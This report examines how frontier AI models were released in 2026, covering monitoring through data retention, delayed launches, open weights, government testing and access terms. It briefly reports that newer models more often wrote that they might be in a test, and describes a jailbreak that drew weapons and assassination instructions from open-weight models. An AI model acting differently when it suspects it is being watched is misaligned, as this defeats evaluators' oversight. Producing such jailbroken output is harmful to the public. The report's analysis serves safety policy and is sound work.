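Institutional checks can also admit the wrong people. Membership of an institution is better evidence of competence than of good intentions, and a state weapons programme may have a real institute with excellent biosafety controls. Outsiders can also get in by using a legitimate user's credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

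### Keeping conversations for monitoring

Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days so that it could catch attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. It already kept ordinary subscribers' conversations, so the rule mainly affected companies whose contracts promised zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic would not store their prompts or the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode those contracts, with no way to opt out. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy rules.

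Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic offered these customers a compromise it had developed with more than 100 of them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's own staff review anything the systems flag. In November the scheme was still in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe.

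The requirement is still in place, despite CX Today's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models with special rules, still sets 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy continues to apply to non-enterprise subscribers, so a large bank can prevent Anthropic from holding its records but a freelance programmer can't.

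The compromise has drawbacks for safety too. If the people misusing the model run the company, the flags go to them. Comparing accounts across companies may be harder when each company holds its own records. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention, so Anthropic loses the evidence it described as necessary. Its real-time classifiers still apply to that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if customers abuse it.

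### Waiting

Delaying a release protects against misuse more completely than any classifier, since nobody outside the company can jailbreak a model they can't reach, but it also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well. OpenAI delayed Astra in August, after tests indicated that it might have critical hacking abilities, and spent the following weeks evaluating it further and strengthening its safeguards. On 3 September it began a staggered release, starting with vetted participants in Daybreak. Paying customers who had expected immediate access complained, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within hours for a "messy rollout".

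Delaying a release is most useful when developers or defenders use the time to prepare. OpenAI could improve its safeguards during the delay, and defenders with early access to a model can fix flaws before attackers get the model. Waiting alone achieves less, because open-weight models may offer similar abilities a few months later. A developer under commercial pressure may also end a delay because a competitor has released a model, whether or not its own safeguards are ready.

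### Publishing the weights

Releasing a model's weights solves several of the problems above. A law firm can run the model on its own machines without sharing its clients' documents with anyone. Students and independent researchers don't have to apply for access. But the developer gives up every safeguard that depends on controlling the service and can never recall the model.

Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that the British security company Mindgard found in July that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot AI's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The jailbroken models produced instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Moonshot began an internal security review and said that the weakness in K2.6 could also let someone run code on computing resources and open an internet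 connection, which raised the possibility of its use in a cyberattack.

Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results, and Aliyeva's article doesn't mention whether anyone checked that the instructions would work. Still, Moonshot took the findings seriously enough to investigate, and its review could lead to better safeguards in its own services and future models. It can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the refusals by retraining, without Mindgard's technique. A jailbreak report on an open-weight model is therefore mainly a warning about the version the developer hosts. The developer's earlier decision to publish a model with those abilities matters more.

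A model's abilities can spread even when its developer keeps the weights private. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says people do this illicitly to Claude on an industrial scale, which can reproduce its capabilities without its safeguards. It also says its techniques on Fable 5.2 reduce the data these people can collect by 90 to 99%. If this is right, distillation has become much harder, but a patient group with many accounts might still collect a lot of data.

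### Government involvement before release

US officials influenced at least one release in 2026 before it happened. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this followed talks with the US government about a framework aligned with an executive order on assessing national security risks. An agreed framework is weaker than a legal duty to wait for approval, but the government had forced the suspension of Fable 5 that month, which showed that it could effectively take a model off the market after release. Developers therefore have good reason to consult officials beforehand, even if no law requires it.

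The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. It doesn't require officials to approve each new model.

Government institutes also test models before release. VPNCentral reported that the US centre CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute would both test GPT-5.4-Cyber. The UK institute and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests can expose a fault while the developer still has time to fix it, but finding a fault does not in itself give testers the power to stop a release.

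Testing before release has another limit. Help Net Security reports that the newest Fable and Mythos models were more likely than other recent Claude models to write that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. Outsiders also have little chance to object before a release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model, so most readers could examine the safety evidence only once customers had access.

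### The terms for the newest models

By December 2026, both companies were offering their strongest general models to paying customers:

| Model | Who can use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and Codex; developers through OpenAI's API | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users; developers directly or through three cloud companies | $8 / $40 |
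| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations; Enterprise customers through Claude Security | $8 / $40 |

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* list who can use Astra and Fable 5.2, respectively. Neither list includes free accounts, so someone who wants to misuse either model usually has to pay and may leave a billing record. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, although developers using the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has closed weights, according to Gray Swan, so Google too can still change the model's safeguards or withdraw it.

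### The cases for wider and narrower release

People who favour wider release point out that a vetted programme can never include most of the people who need to defend themselves. Chris Boehm, a technology officer at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that giving a capability to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". By his figures, the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed each year has risen from about 6,500 to over 48,000 in a decade. Small companies and volunteer programmers have to deal with these vulnerabilities too, but few will ever join a programme like Glasswing.

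Early access has clearly helped those who had it. Mozilla used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. An organisation without access may still have bugs of this kind, and attackers will be able to look for them once open-weight models catch up. On this view, restricting access mostly delays defenders, because attackers can wait or use other tools.

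Advocates of narrower release answer that a developer that blocks too much can loosen its safeguards the next month, as Anthropic did with Fable, but one that blocks too little can't undo a resulting catastrophe. Determined experts have repeatedly found ways past good safeguards, and evidence that a model helps defenders is also evidence that it could help attackers. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos identified were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. An attacker who got past Fable's safeguards could look for those same bugs, and the software's owners could not rely on the other tested models to find them.

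In biology, advocates of narrow release can also cite Anthropic's statement that it found examples in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that this claim met some scepticism. It also quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, who sees the life sciences as by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. If he is right, every month that biologists go without the best model also does harm by delaying those benefits, though this harm is much harder to see than an attack.

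The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly defenders repair the flaws that a model finds. Wide release would leave attackers with less to exploit if most organisations could act as Mozilla did, but attackers would benefit first if most are more like a hospital that can't switch off its machines. The sides also disagree about how many malicious users depend on a closed model, since an attacker who would do equally well with an open-weight model loses nothing when a closed one refuses him. In biology, the most important unknown is how much current models help someone doing real laboratory work, and the only sizeable trial used models from 2025.

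On present evidence, the case for wider release is stronger for finding flaws than for building exploits, because a defender can fix a flaw without a working attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn roughly that line for their general models. The case for caution is stronger in biology, where defences take longer to build and the worst outcome is much worse. Better evidence would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because people who accept the same estimates can still differ over how many small but certain losses to honest users they would accept to reduce the chance of catastrophe.
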